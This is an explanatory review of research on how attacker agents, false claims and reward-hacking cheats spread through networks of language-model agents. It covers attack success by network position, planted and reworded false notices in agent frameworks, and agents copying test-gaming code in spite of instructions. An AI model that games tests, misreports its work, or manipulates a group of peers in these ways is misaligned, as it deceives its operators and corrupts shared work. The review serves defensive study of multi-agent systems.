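*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates that opinions settle if every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and at least one agent has some attachment to its prior belief. Each final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting ones, but the agents need not agree. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, four agents start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the third never moves. If the other three yield fully, all four end at 0.6. If the three keep attachments of 21% to 29% to their starting opinions, they end at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

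Agents' attachment to their starting beliefs also limits errors that no attacker causes. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how four language models distort opinions when they pass them on as text, and found that each model had its own bias. In groups whose agents yielded fully, the distortion built up each round into a confident wrong consensus. Groups of the same models that stayed attached to their starting beliefs ended much closer to the undistorted result.

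### The attacker's share of the final opinion

When the model includes honest agents' attachment to their starting opinions, the attacker no longer fully determines the group's final opinions. Abedini and colleagues calculate the share $r$ of the group's average final opinion that comes from the attacker's starting opinion, which Proskurnikov and Tempo call influence centrality. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of agents including the attacker, $\psi$ is the susceptibility shared by all honest agents, and $w$ is the share of an honest neighbour's attention to peers that goes to the attacker.

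$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

$$r_{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(N-1)\,w\psi}{N\,\big(1-\psi(1-w)\big)}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\,\big(1-\psi^2(1-w)\big)}$$

A leaf is an agent at the edge of a star, with a single link. The term $1/N$ appears in all three formulas because the average includes the attacker's own opinion.

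The rest of each formula follows from how the false opinion reaches the other agents. If the attacker is the hub, each of the other $N-1$ agents hears only the attacker, so a fraction $\psi$ of its final opinion comes from the attacker. In a complete graph, let $h$ be the fraction of an honest agent's final opinion that comes from the attacker. The agent hears the attacker directly with weight $w$ and second-hand, through the other honest agents, with weight $1-w$. So $h = \psi\,(w + (1-w)h)$, which gives $h = \psi w/(1-\psi(1-w))$. If the attacker is a leaf, its opinion reaches the other leaves only through the honest hub and loses strength at both steps, which is why the formula contains $\psi^2$.

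For six agents with $\psi = 0.6$ and equal attention, $w$ is 1/5, or 0.2, and the results are:

| Attacker's place | Share of the average final opinion | Share of the average honest agent's opinion | Susceptibility above which the attacker holds a majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Complete graph | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

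Every figure in the second column includes 0.17 from the attacker's own opinion, which makes the differences between positions look smaller than they are. The average honest agent moves more than five times as far toward an attacker at the hub as toward one at a leaf.

The order of the three positions is the same for any group of at least three agents and any $\psi$ and $w$ between 0 and 1. Abedini and colleagues' proof of this uses expressions that differ from their formulas, but the order follows directly from the formulas. The hub's share exceeds the complete graph's because $w/(1-\psi(1-w))$ is always below 1. The leaf's share is smaller than the complete graph's because its formula has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator.

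The hub's formula doesn't contain $w$ because $w$ describes how an agent divides its attention among its peers, and an agent at the edge of a star has only one peer, the hub. If it distrusts the hub, it has no other peer to turn to, so it can only rely more on its own prior belief, which means lowering $\psi$. Trust scores, which Abedini and colleagues also tested as a defence, can therefore help here only if they lower an agent's total attention to its peers.

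The effect of group size also depends on the attacker's position. With 101 agents, equal attention and $\psi = 0.6$, the attacker's share is 60% at the hub, 2.5% in the complete graph and 1.5% at a leaf. Adding agents to the edge of a star lowers the hub's share only slightly, from 67% to 60%, because each newcomer hears only the hub, which determines the same fraction $\psi$ of the newcomer's opinion. The share falls towards $\psi$ because the attacker's own opinion becomes a smaller part of the average. In the other two arrangements, every honest newcomer takes some attention away from the attacker, so the share tends to zero.

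That last result holds only if agents give equal attention to everyone they hear. If the attacker is persuasive enough to keep 20% of its neighbours' attention however many others they hear, adding honest agents is a much weaker defence, because the attacker's share in a very large group still tends to 23% in the complete graph and 10% at a leaf.

An attacker at the hub holds a majority share when $\psi > (N-2)/(2(N-1))$. With six agents, it needs more than three of the six opinions. It already has its own, and each of the five others contributes $\psi$, so $1 + 5\psi$ must exceed 3, which gives a threshold of 0.4. The threshold rises toward 0.5 as the group grows. In a complete graph of six agents with $\psi = 0.6$, the attacker would need more than 44% of every honest agent's attention instead of 20%. As a leaf, it would need 97% of the hub's attention.

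### Testing position with language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. The 100 common-sense questions came from the CommonsenseQA dataset and the 100 tool questions from ToolBench. Besides groups of six, they ran groups of four and eight, each with one attacker and ten rounds of messages, as before. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), lead author Samira Abedini says that in an open network, a company could configure its agent to steer the group's decision to the company's advantage.

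The attack success rates for six agents (0.65 at the hub, 0.33 in the complete graph and 0.24 at a leaf) are very close to the calculated shares (0.67, 0.36 and 0.26) only by coincidence. The calculated share measures how far the average opinion moves, includes the attacker's own opinion and depends on a value of $\psi$ picked for illustration. The success rate counts only honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

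The attacker's share and its success rate can differ widely. Suppose a question has two options and all five honest agents initially give the wrong one a probability of 10%. With $\psi = 0.6$, they end at 64% if the attacker is the hub, so all five switch and the success rate is 1. They end at 31% in the complete graph, and none ends above 25% with a leaf attacker, so the success rate is 0 in both cases. If $\psi$ were 0.4, the hub attacker's share would fall only from 0.67 to 0.50, but its success rate would drop from 1 to 0 because the honest agents would end at 46%.

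The experiment does support the predicted order of the three positions. Averaging the published results over both datasets and all instructions to the honest agents gives the same order for every model:

| Model | Hub | Complete graph | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
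| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Position made a large difference for GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, which rarely gave in to one dissenter among several peers but often did when the dissenter was the only peer they heard. It mattered much less for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which gave in more than half the time even to a leaf attacker. This is consistent with the formulas, in which all three shares approach 1 as $\psi$ approaches 1, so an attacker gains little from a better position.

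The researchers also varied how agreeable and persuasive they told the honest agents to be. Across all models, the attacker's success rate at the hub was 0.80 when the honest agents were told to be highly agreeable and 0.51 when they were told to be moderately agreeable. (The caption of the results table calls this trait stubbornness, but the paper describes the attacker as highly stubborn and gives it the low setting.) The averages of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 therefore depend partly on how many of the tested groups were highly agreeable. With medium agreeableness alone, the rates were 0.51, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively.

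The formulas predict that higher susceptibility increases the attacker's share in every position, but for two models, high agreeableness didn't always help the attacker. For GPT-OSS-120B, it raised the attacker's success rate at the hub from 0.21 to 0.95 but lowered it in the complete graph from 0.14 to below 0.05. GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that an agreeable agent in a complete graph also agrees with its four honest peers, so the attacker gets less than an equal share of its attention.

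Larger groups were generally harder to mislead, but going from four to eight agents helped least when the attacker was the hub. The formulas give the same pattern. With $\psi = 0.6$ and equal attention, doubling the group in this way lowers the attacker's share from 0.70 to 0.65 at the hub, from 0.50 to 0.28 in the complete graph and from 0.39 to 0.20 at a leaf.

One discussion shows how a leaf attacker can still win. A user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest agents, running Gemini 3 Flash, initially chose the messaging tool. The attacker promoted a pet-food tool. The hub switched to the pet-food tool after one round, and the other four honest agents had followed after two. The group kept this answer through round ten. The hub's probability for the wrong tool reached 0.8 in the first round. If the hub and its honest neighbours all started at about 0.1, an averaging agent could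 jump that far only by giving the attacker nearly 80% of its weight. The attacker was only one of the five agents the hub heard from, so a model in which the hub weighs them equally describes this discussion poorly.

### How well the model fits

Abedini explains in idw's report that earlier work compared agents' answers in the first and last rounds, while the team wanted to know what happened in between. The researchers therefore fitted the parameters of the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the probabilities that the agents reported in each round. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model accounts for. Averages for the language models and datasets ranged from 0.851 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash.

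A flexible formula can fit almost any smooth curve after the fact, so the researchers also fitted the parameters to the opinions up to round seven and used them to predict rounds eight to ten. $R^2$ for these predictions ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. This is better evidence, but the test is still not very hard. Abedini and colleagues report that opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that repeated the round-seven opinions would probably also score well, but they don't give that comparison. Predicting the whole discussion from the first round or two would be much more informative.

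The values of $\psi$ and the attention weights also come from fitting the model to the same discussion it describes. Some values reproduce what the agents did, but a designer who has only the network and the agents' instructions doesn't know them in advance. The experiments covered groups of at most eight agents, a single attacker and questions with one correct option out of five. Agents that write a report or a program together have no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to, so it's not clear how well the model would describe them.

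Susceptibility may not be a stable property of an agent. In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to discussions of exam questions among GPT-5.4 mini agents and found that the fitted parameters changed from question to question. Which agent gained influence depended mainly on how confident it was relative to the others. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated an agent's starting probabilities were, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty.

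By this measure, in the text-message discussion, an honest agent that gave the right tool a 70% probability had a confidence of about 0.37, while the attacker's was 1. An attacker can claim certainty on every question, including those where honest agents are unsure. If Bause and colleagues are right about confidence, an attacker that can choose when to attack will do best on those questions, even if the same agents resist it easily on others.

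## How a single false claim spreads through a team

In the averaging models, an agent's opinion moves by degrees, but an agent adopts many false claims either completely or not at all. For example, its code either requires version 2 of a library or it doesn't. Xie and colleagues therefore treat adoption as a yes-or-no event and borrow a model from epidemiology, in which agents catch a claim from their neighbours and sometimes recover from it.

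### The contagion model

Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. Two numbers control how it changes:

- $\beta$ is the chance that one neighbour that holds the claim gets the agent to adopt it in the next round.
- $\delta$ is the chance that an agent that holds the claim drops it in a given round, for example because it checks a source.

If several neighbours hold the claim, each makes a separate attempt, and the agent escapes only if all of them fail. With $\beta = 0.3$, one such neighbour gives a 30% chance of adoption, two give $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$, and five give 83%. Since each neighbour $j$ holds the claim only with probability $s_j(t)$, the full update is

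$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1 - \prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

where the product runs over the agents that $i$ hears. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and has now adopted it.

This model makes the strong assumption that neighbours with the right answer have no effect on an agent, whereas in the averaging models they pull it back toward that answer. An agent with one misled neighbour and nineteen honest ones is therefore exactly as likely to adopt the claim as an agent whose only neighbour is misled.

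### When a claim grows

While few agents hold the claim, an agent rarely hears it from two neighbours at once, so the product reduces to a simple sum:

$$s(t+1) \approx \big[(1-\delta)I + \beta A\big]\,s(t)$$

The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever one agent hears another and a 0 elsewhere. After a few rounds, adoption grows or shrinks by roughly the same factor each time, $1 - \delta + \beta\rho(A)$. Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ in absolute value. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, which means

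$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ works like an effective number of neighbours. If every agent has $d$ neighbours, $\rho$ is exactly $d$, so a complete graph of six agents has $\rho = 5$. For a six-agent star, suppose the centre has adoption $h$ and each outer agent has $l$. Multiplying by $A$ gives the centre $5l$ and each outer agent $h$. Both values scale by the same factor $\rho$ only if $5l = \rho h$ and $h = \rho l$, so $\rho^2 = 5$ and $\rho = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, a claim would shrink by about 8% a round in the star and grow by 20% a round in the complete graph.

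With two-way links, a claim does most damage when it starts at the agent with the largest entry in the leading eigenvector of $A$. A claim that starts at one agent soon spreads in the pattern given by this eigenvector, which keeps its shape, and the pattern's size is proportional to that agent's entry. In the star, the centre's entry is $\sqrt{5}$ times that of an outer agent, so a claim that starts at the centre leads to about 2.2 times as much early adoption as one that starts at the edge. In a complete graph all entries are equal, so the starting point doesn't matter.

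In the nine-agent network with two groups and a bridge, the two connectors have the highest scores. The six ordinary members each have 85% of a connector's score, and the bridge, B, has 63%. Influence weights give the same order, with B last even though it has the highest betweenness.

The condition describes only growth through feedback, in which agents pass a claim back and forth. In a one-way chain nothing comes back, so $\rho = 0$ and the condition predicts no growth, but a claim can still reach every agent once. The condition also assumes that only a small share of agents hold the claim, and in a four-agent team a single agent is already a quarter of the group. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

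### Tests on six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues ran teams of three or four agents in six widely used frameworks (software packages for building groups of agents). They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it.

By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the six frameworks, and adoption reached 89.2% in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the claim. The shape of the network mainly affected the timing. Adoption rose one agent at a time in chains, while in stars it jumped once the central agent had adopted the claim. Where all agents shared one conversation, forming a complete graph, the claim reached everyone within three messages.

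Where the claim started mattered much more. In LangGraph, which arranges agents in a star, adoption was 100% when the claim started at the central supervisor and 9.7% when it started at a worker. In CrewAI, also a star, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. The leading eigenvector correctly ranks the supervisor above a worker, but for a four-agent star it predicts a ratio of about 1.7, and the observed ratios were about 10 and 6. This is probably because the model gives every link the same $\beta$, while a worker probably follows a supervisor's instruction more readily than a supervisor accepts a worker's report. If these figures are shares of agents, as in the first test, 9.7% is less than one agent in four, so in many runs even the worker that received the notice can't have used it.

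Because a claim planted in an agent's own instructions has an advantage over an outsider's message, Xie and colleagues also sent false claims as ordinary messages. The attack success rate in this test was the share of tasks whose final product contained the error. A plainly stated claim rarely succeeded in more than about 12% of tasks. When the researchers reworded the same claim to look like a legitimate part of the team's work, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of tasks in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The chance of adoption depends heavily on how the message is worded, which the graph doesn't show.

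### Why late correction costs more

The product formula gives one reason to correct a claim early. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3 and somebody corrects one agent in a complete graph of six. If one other agent still holds the claim, the corrected agent has a 30% chance of adopting it again in the next round. If all five others still hold it, the chance is 83%. Correcting agents one at a time may therefore achieve little once the claim has spread.

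The other reason is that agents build on what they have adopted. In a software team, a false claim about a library goes into the design, then the code and then the tests, so a late correction contradicts all three. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a project, the team had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. These figures measure how much work somebody would have to redo, but not whether agents resisted the correction or whether it worked.

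In Xie and colleagues' model, an agent that drops a claim can catch it again immediately. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, add a state for agents that have rejected the claim and still have the evidence against it. Such an agent is immune until it loses that evidence, which can happen when old messages drop out of its context. If all agents are alike, the number of new adoptions that each early one causes is the product of three factors:

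1. the share of agents that don't already have the correction
2. the share of agents hearing the claim that adopt it instead of rejecting it
3. the number of times an agent exposes others to the claim before somebody corrects it

Halving any of the three halves the spread. A correction that agents keep in memory therefore does more than one that they see once.

### Why the graph is not enough

In the contagion model, $A$ describes the network and $\beta$ describes how readily agents adopt a claim. If the model separated the two successfully, $\beta$ would be about the same in every network. To check, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword, had all five exchange messages for five rounds, and fitted $\beta$ to how fast the codeword spread. The fitted $\beta$ was 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a complete graph.

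For five agents, $\rho$ is 2 in the star and 4 in the complete graph, so based on structure alone, the codeword should spread about twice as fast in the complete graph. But with the fitted values, $\beta\rho$ is nearly the same, at 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the complete graph. Divided attention would explain this, because an agent in the complete graph reads four messages a round, so each one probably has less effect.

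These fits are weak evidence for the model itself. Each has two free parameters and only four data points, and the starting values spread the first adoptions evenly over all agents, so the fit ignores where the codeword started. A codeword also has no meaning that an agent could doubt. The fits to real attack messages show that $\beta$ differs even between networks of the same shape:

| Framework | Shape | Final adoption, claim in instructions | Fitted $\beta$, claim in messages |
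|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% | 0.99 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 0.59 |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 0.47 |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 0.22 |
| AutoGen | Complete graph | 100% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | Complete graph | 100% | 0.27 |

Niu and colleagues show that the effect of extra links depends on whether each sender's influence is split among its recipients. If each link has a fixed strength, every new link adds exposure and the claim spreads faster. If each sender has a fixed total influence to split, the threshold for the claim to spread is the same in every network, because each new recipient weakens the sender's existing links in exact proportion. Real teams probably fall between these two cases.

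The researchers tested the first case with six agents running Grok 4.3, on 36 invented questions. One agent started with a false answer. On average, it convinced 0.67 neighbours in a ring, 1.33 when every agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 in a complete graph. The share of neighbours convinced was one third in all three networks, so the extra links mattered only because more agents heard the claim. In the 12 discussions they let run to the end, the claim spread to 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks.

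### NetSafe

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker's position in a network matters. The study put one attacker among six GPT-4o-mini agents and had them discuss 153 true-or-false statements for ten rounds. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star network. It fell to 75.0% in a tree, 78.2% in a ring, 80.4% in a complete graph and 84.2% in a chain. The star also did worst on common-sense questions. On multi-step maths problems, accuracy ended between 83% and 86% in all five networks, probably because agents can check a calculation.

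Yu and colleagues conclude in the published 2025 version that more connected networks are more vulnerable. Their results don't really support this, since the complete graph has the most links and came second best on the true-or-false statements. The attacker's entry in the leading eigenvector explains the order much better. It was highest in the star, then in the tree, then equal in the ring and the complete graph, and lowest in the chain. Yu and colleagues also calculated this measure and found a rank correlation of −0.90 with accuracy on two of the three question sets. The contagion model predicts a negative correlation, because a better-placed attacker should leave the group less accurate, but they took the negative sign as evidence that standard graph measures are of little use for judging safety.

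The leading eigenvector seems to be a better guide to where an attacker is dangerous than the spectral radius is to which network is dangerous. The spectral radius is 2 for the ring and 5 for the complete graph, yet the honest agents in the complete graph ended up slightly more accurate than those in the ring, as one would expect if agents with more neighbours pay less attention to each.

The "star" in these experiments was apparently a hub whose outer agents were also linked to each other in a ring, since the published scores match that layout. If so, the 29.7% drop occurred even though every outer agent could also receive messages from two honest neighbours.

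Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, measured the spread itself by estimating a reproduction number for false claims among six agents that ran on different models. A claim sustains itself if this number is above 1. Without a defence, the number averaged 1.08 and was highest in heavy-tailed networks, at 1.21. With only six agents, a heavy-tailed network is little more than a hub with a few extra links, so this result mostly repeats the finding about hubs.

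### Cheating as something agents copy

A forbidden way of working can also spread through a team. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

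When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

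Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

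The single planted cheater can't explain most of this cheating. In the first round after it cheated, only its six neighbours could have seen the cheat, but about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (11%) cheated. Many agents must have started cheating independently. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents behind the 44% and 2% figures also weren't randomly assigned to have cheating neighbours, so those that did may have differed in other ways. The team experiments, in which Vaid randomly varied what the record contained, are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

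Every agent had six neighbours, so these networks had no hubs, although working systems often develop them on their own. The experiment therefore can't show how much faster cheating would spread from a hub. The links were either clustered, so that an agent's neighbours also saw each other's work, or random. The spectral radius is 6 in both cases. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

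Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted. This is better evidence for consensus inertia than a count of flawed rounds, because it shows that the same correction has less effect once the error is marked as accepted.

Cheating can also outlast the agent that introduced it. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, each agent in a line wrote code after seeing $k$ passing submissions from the agent before it. Only the first agent had learned to cheat in training. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of passing submissions are cheats. The next agent then has a chance of about $kx$ of seeing one, and cheats with probability $\theta_1$ if it does. Without cheats in view, it solves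 the problem honestly with probability $u_0$. The new fraction of cheats among passing submissions is therefore about

$$\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

Cheating grows if $k\theta_1 > u_0$. With $k = 5$ examples and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, the left side is 0.5, so cheating dies out on a problem the agent solves 80% of the time ($u_0 = 0.8$) and grows on one it solves 30% of the time ($u_0 = 0.3$). Hard problems produce few honest solutions to dilute the cheats. Cheating did grow in some of the chains on hard problems, and the code comments that justified it became more persuasive along the way.

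Models differed widely in how often they cheated. Given ten examples of the most contagious cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when Hu and colleagues told agents that their first attempt had failed and let them try again, GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of those cases. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, while all the OpenAI models did. A model's behavior in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

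### Contagion or trust

In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, adopting the false claim was a sensible decision, not the result of mere contact, as the word "contagion" suggests. Every agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and every false report from a peer had a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the source with the higher stated reliability and said they were unsure when the two were equal. Only the agents with sources at 74% and 78% adopted the false claim, so the share that adopted it was always one third. Because the instructions set up this comparison, the result shows that false claims can spread through reasonable deference, but not how often they do.

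Each agent acted reasonably, but the network still had a problem because an agent that had adopted the claim passed it on with the same 80% label, although it had no new evidence. The agents weighed the reports correctly, but the label was too high for a repeated report.

Trust explains part of the cheating too. An acceptance label is evidence of what the team's operator tolerates, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, even with no example to copy. But many agents also copied cheats that had been rejected, which trust in the labels doesn't explain. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since a teammate's cheat is working code for a test that no honest program can pass.

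The two explanations call for different defences. If agents defer to evidence, accurate labels and a record of who first made a claim should stop much of the spread. If exposure alone is enough, a defence has to keep the claim out of other agents' contexts, as the message-checking layer proposed by Xie and colleagues is meant to do. The evidence so far suggests that agents both defer to evidence and copy claims they have merely seen. A rejection label leaves the cheat in the shared record, where every later agent can read it, and Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat would stop the copying.

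## Overturning an agreement in large populations

An agent can often adopt a false claim and still work with its peers, but it can't abandon a shared convention as easily, because its choices would no longer match theirs. If a thousand agents mark finished work as "done", the first one to write "closed" causes errors for itself and the others. Agents therefore have a reason to keep an established convention, and replacing it usually takes more than one attacker.

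### The naming game

Researchers use the naming game to study conventions. Two agents meet, and each picks a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Then another pair meets. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, but it usually emerges.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language-model agents in groups of 24 meet in pairs and each pick a letter from a list of ten. Agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five meetings, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the groups settled on one letter within about 15 rounds of 24 meetings each.

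With only two words to choose from, the letters Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a word that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. Its first choice showed no clear preference, but after two mismatches in a row it favoured M. It chose M 85% of the time after playing M and then Q, but chose Q only 45% of the time after playing Q and then M. Differences like this add up over many meetings, so groups settle on one word more often than the other. The researchers call the favoured word the strong convention and the other the weak one.

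### The critical fraction

The critical fraction is the smallest committed minority that flips a convention in at least half of the runs. The idea comes from a simpler, rule-based naming game in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says one word from its list. If the listener also has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) found a critical fraction of about 10% when everyone can meet everyone, in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. Below that fraction, the time to flip grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never flips. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. The critical fraction depends on the game's rules, and is about 7% if only the listener updates its list (*Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*,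 2015).

Experiments with people suggest a higher threshold, about 25%. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a study in which 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name for a face. Committed minorities of 15% to 35% then promoted a new name.

For language models, Flint Ashery and colleagues found critical fractions from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which word the group had started with. The 2% came from groups of 48 agents running Llama 3, where it amounts to one agent. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weak convention even without a committed agent.

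### Ten thousand agents

Calling a language model for every meeting would cost too much in a population of thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) replaced the model with a lookup table. With two words, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers showed the model each memory and recorded the probability it gave to each word. Simulated agents then drew their words from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of live models.

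Passaro and colleagues used the tables for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 to simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared a complete graph, a random regular graph with four links per agent, and two heavy-tailed graphs. One was the very uneven graph described earlier, with up to 100 links per agent. In the other, 84% of agents had four or five links. The 11 word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old", came from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

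The network affected how agreement first formed. QwQ agents with four links took up to 12 times as long to agree as those in a complete graph. For two of GPT-4o's word pairs, agents in the sparsest network usually settled on the opposite word. Llama populations of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" in a complete graph, but always did when every agent had four links.

The researchers tested attacks on populations of 10,000. Every honest agent started with a memory of five matches on the established word, and each candidate number of committed agents got 200 runs. The median critical fractions, across all four models, 11 word pairs and both directions of attack, were:

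| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Attacks from hubs were never harder than attacks from random positions, which were never harder than attacks from the agents with the fewest links. But 2.6% of 10,000 agents is 260, not one. The mean for hubs on the very uneven network was higher, at 9.0%, because some conventions were nearly impossible to overturn.

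### Why hubs count for more

In these simulations, each meeting takes place on a link picked at random. A network of $N$ agents with an average of $\langle k \rangle$ links each has $N\langle k \rangle/2$ links in total, so an agent with $k$ links takes part in any given meeting with probability $2k/(N\langle k \rangle)$. A round has $N$ meetings. After $t$ rounds, the agent has therefore taken part in an expected

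$$n_k(t) = \frac{2kt}{\langle k \rangle}$$

meetings. On the very uneven network, where $\langle k \rangle = 8.64$, an agent with 100 links has about 23 meetings per round and an agent with four links has 0.93.

This difference in exposure can explain the medians. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 54.8 links each, which gives them about 16% of all link ends and the same share of places in meetings. A random 16% of agents also fill about 16% of the places, and the 35% with the fewest links come within a percentage point of that. On the more even network, the same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions. In the median case, therefore, a committed minority wins once it takes part in enough of the conversations, regardless of how many agents that takes.

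Individual word pairs fit this pattern less well. With QwQ and the pair "wife" and "husband", the easier direction of attack required 7.0% of agents at the hubs or 21.8% at random positions. The hub agents fill roughly 29% of the places, which is more than the 21.8% needed at random positions.

Hubs might also benefit from having the same neighbours throughout. Passaro and colleagues tested this with a control that redrew all the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of links the same. They measured how many rounds agents took to reach a given rate of successful matches while a convention was forming. With fixed links, agents with few links typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs. Redrawing the links left the hubs' lead almost unchanged at a success rate of 80%, so exposure alone explains it there. At 60%, the lead usually grew, because agents with few links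 lost the early agreements they had reached with their fixed neighbours. The control did not cover attacks on conventions, so the evidence that exposure also explains the critical fractions is indirect.

The hubs' advantage would be smaller if every agent started one conversation per round with a random neighbour. An agent with $k$ links would then have about $1 + k/\langle k \rangle$ meetings per round, so an agent with 100 links would have about nine times as many as one with four, instead of 25 times as many.

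### When a handful of agents is enough

Llama populations were sometimes far more fragile. The weak convention was stable on its own for nine word pairs, while for the other two, Llama populations abandoned it without any committed agents. For six of the nine stable pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 overturned the convention. The search for the threshold was accurate only to about 100 agents, so these counts show that very few were needed but are too imprecise to rank the pairs reliably.

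At the other extreme, 27 combinations of model, word pair, network and position had a critical fraction of at least 95%. In QwQ populations on a complete graph, with the pair "young" and "old", flipping the convention took 99.2% of agents in one direction and 0.3% in the other. An attacker who pushes a population toward the word its model already favors needs very little advantage from network position.

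A flipped population may not flip back when the attackers leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told each of 50 agents what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. Across nine models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m + h)\big)\big]$$

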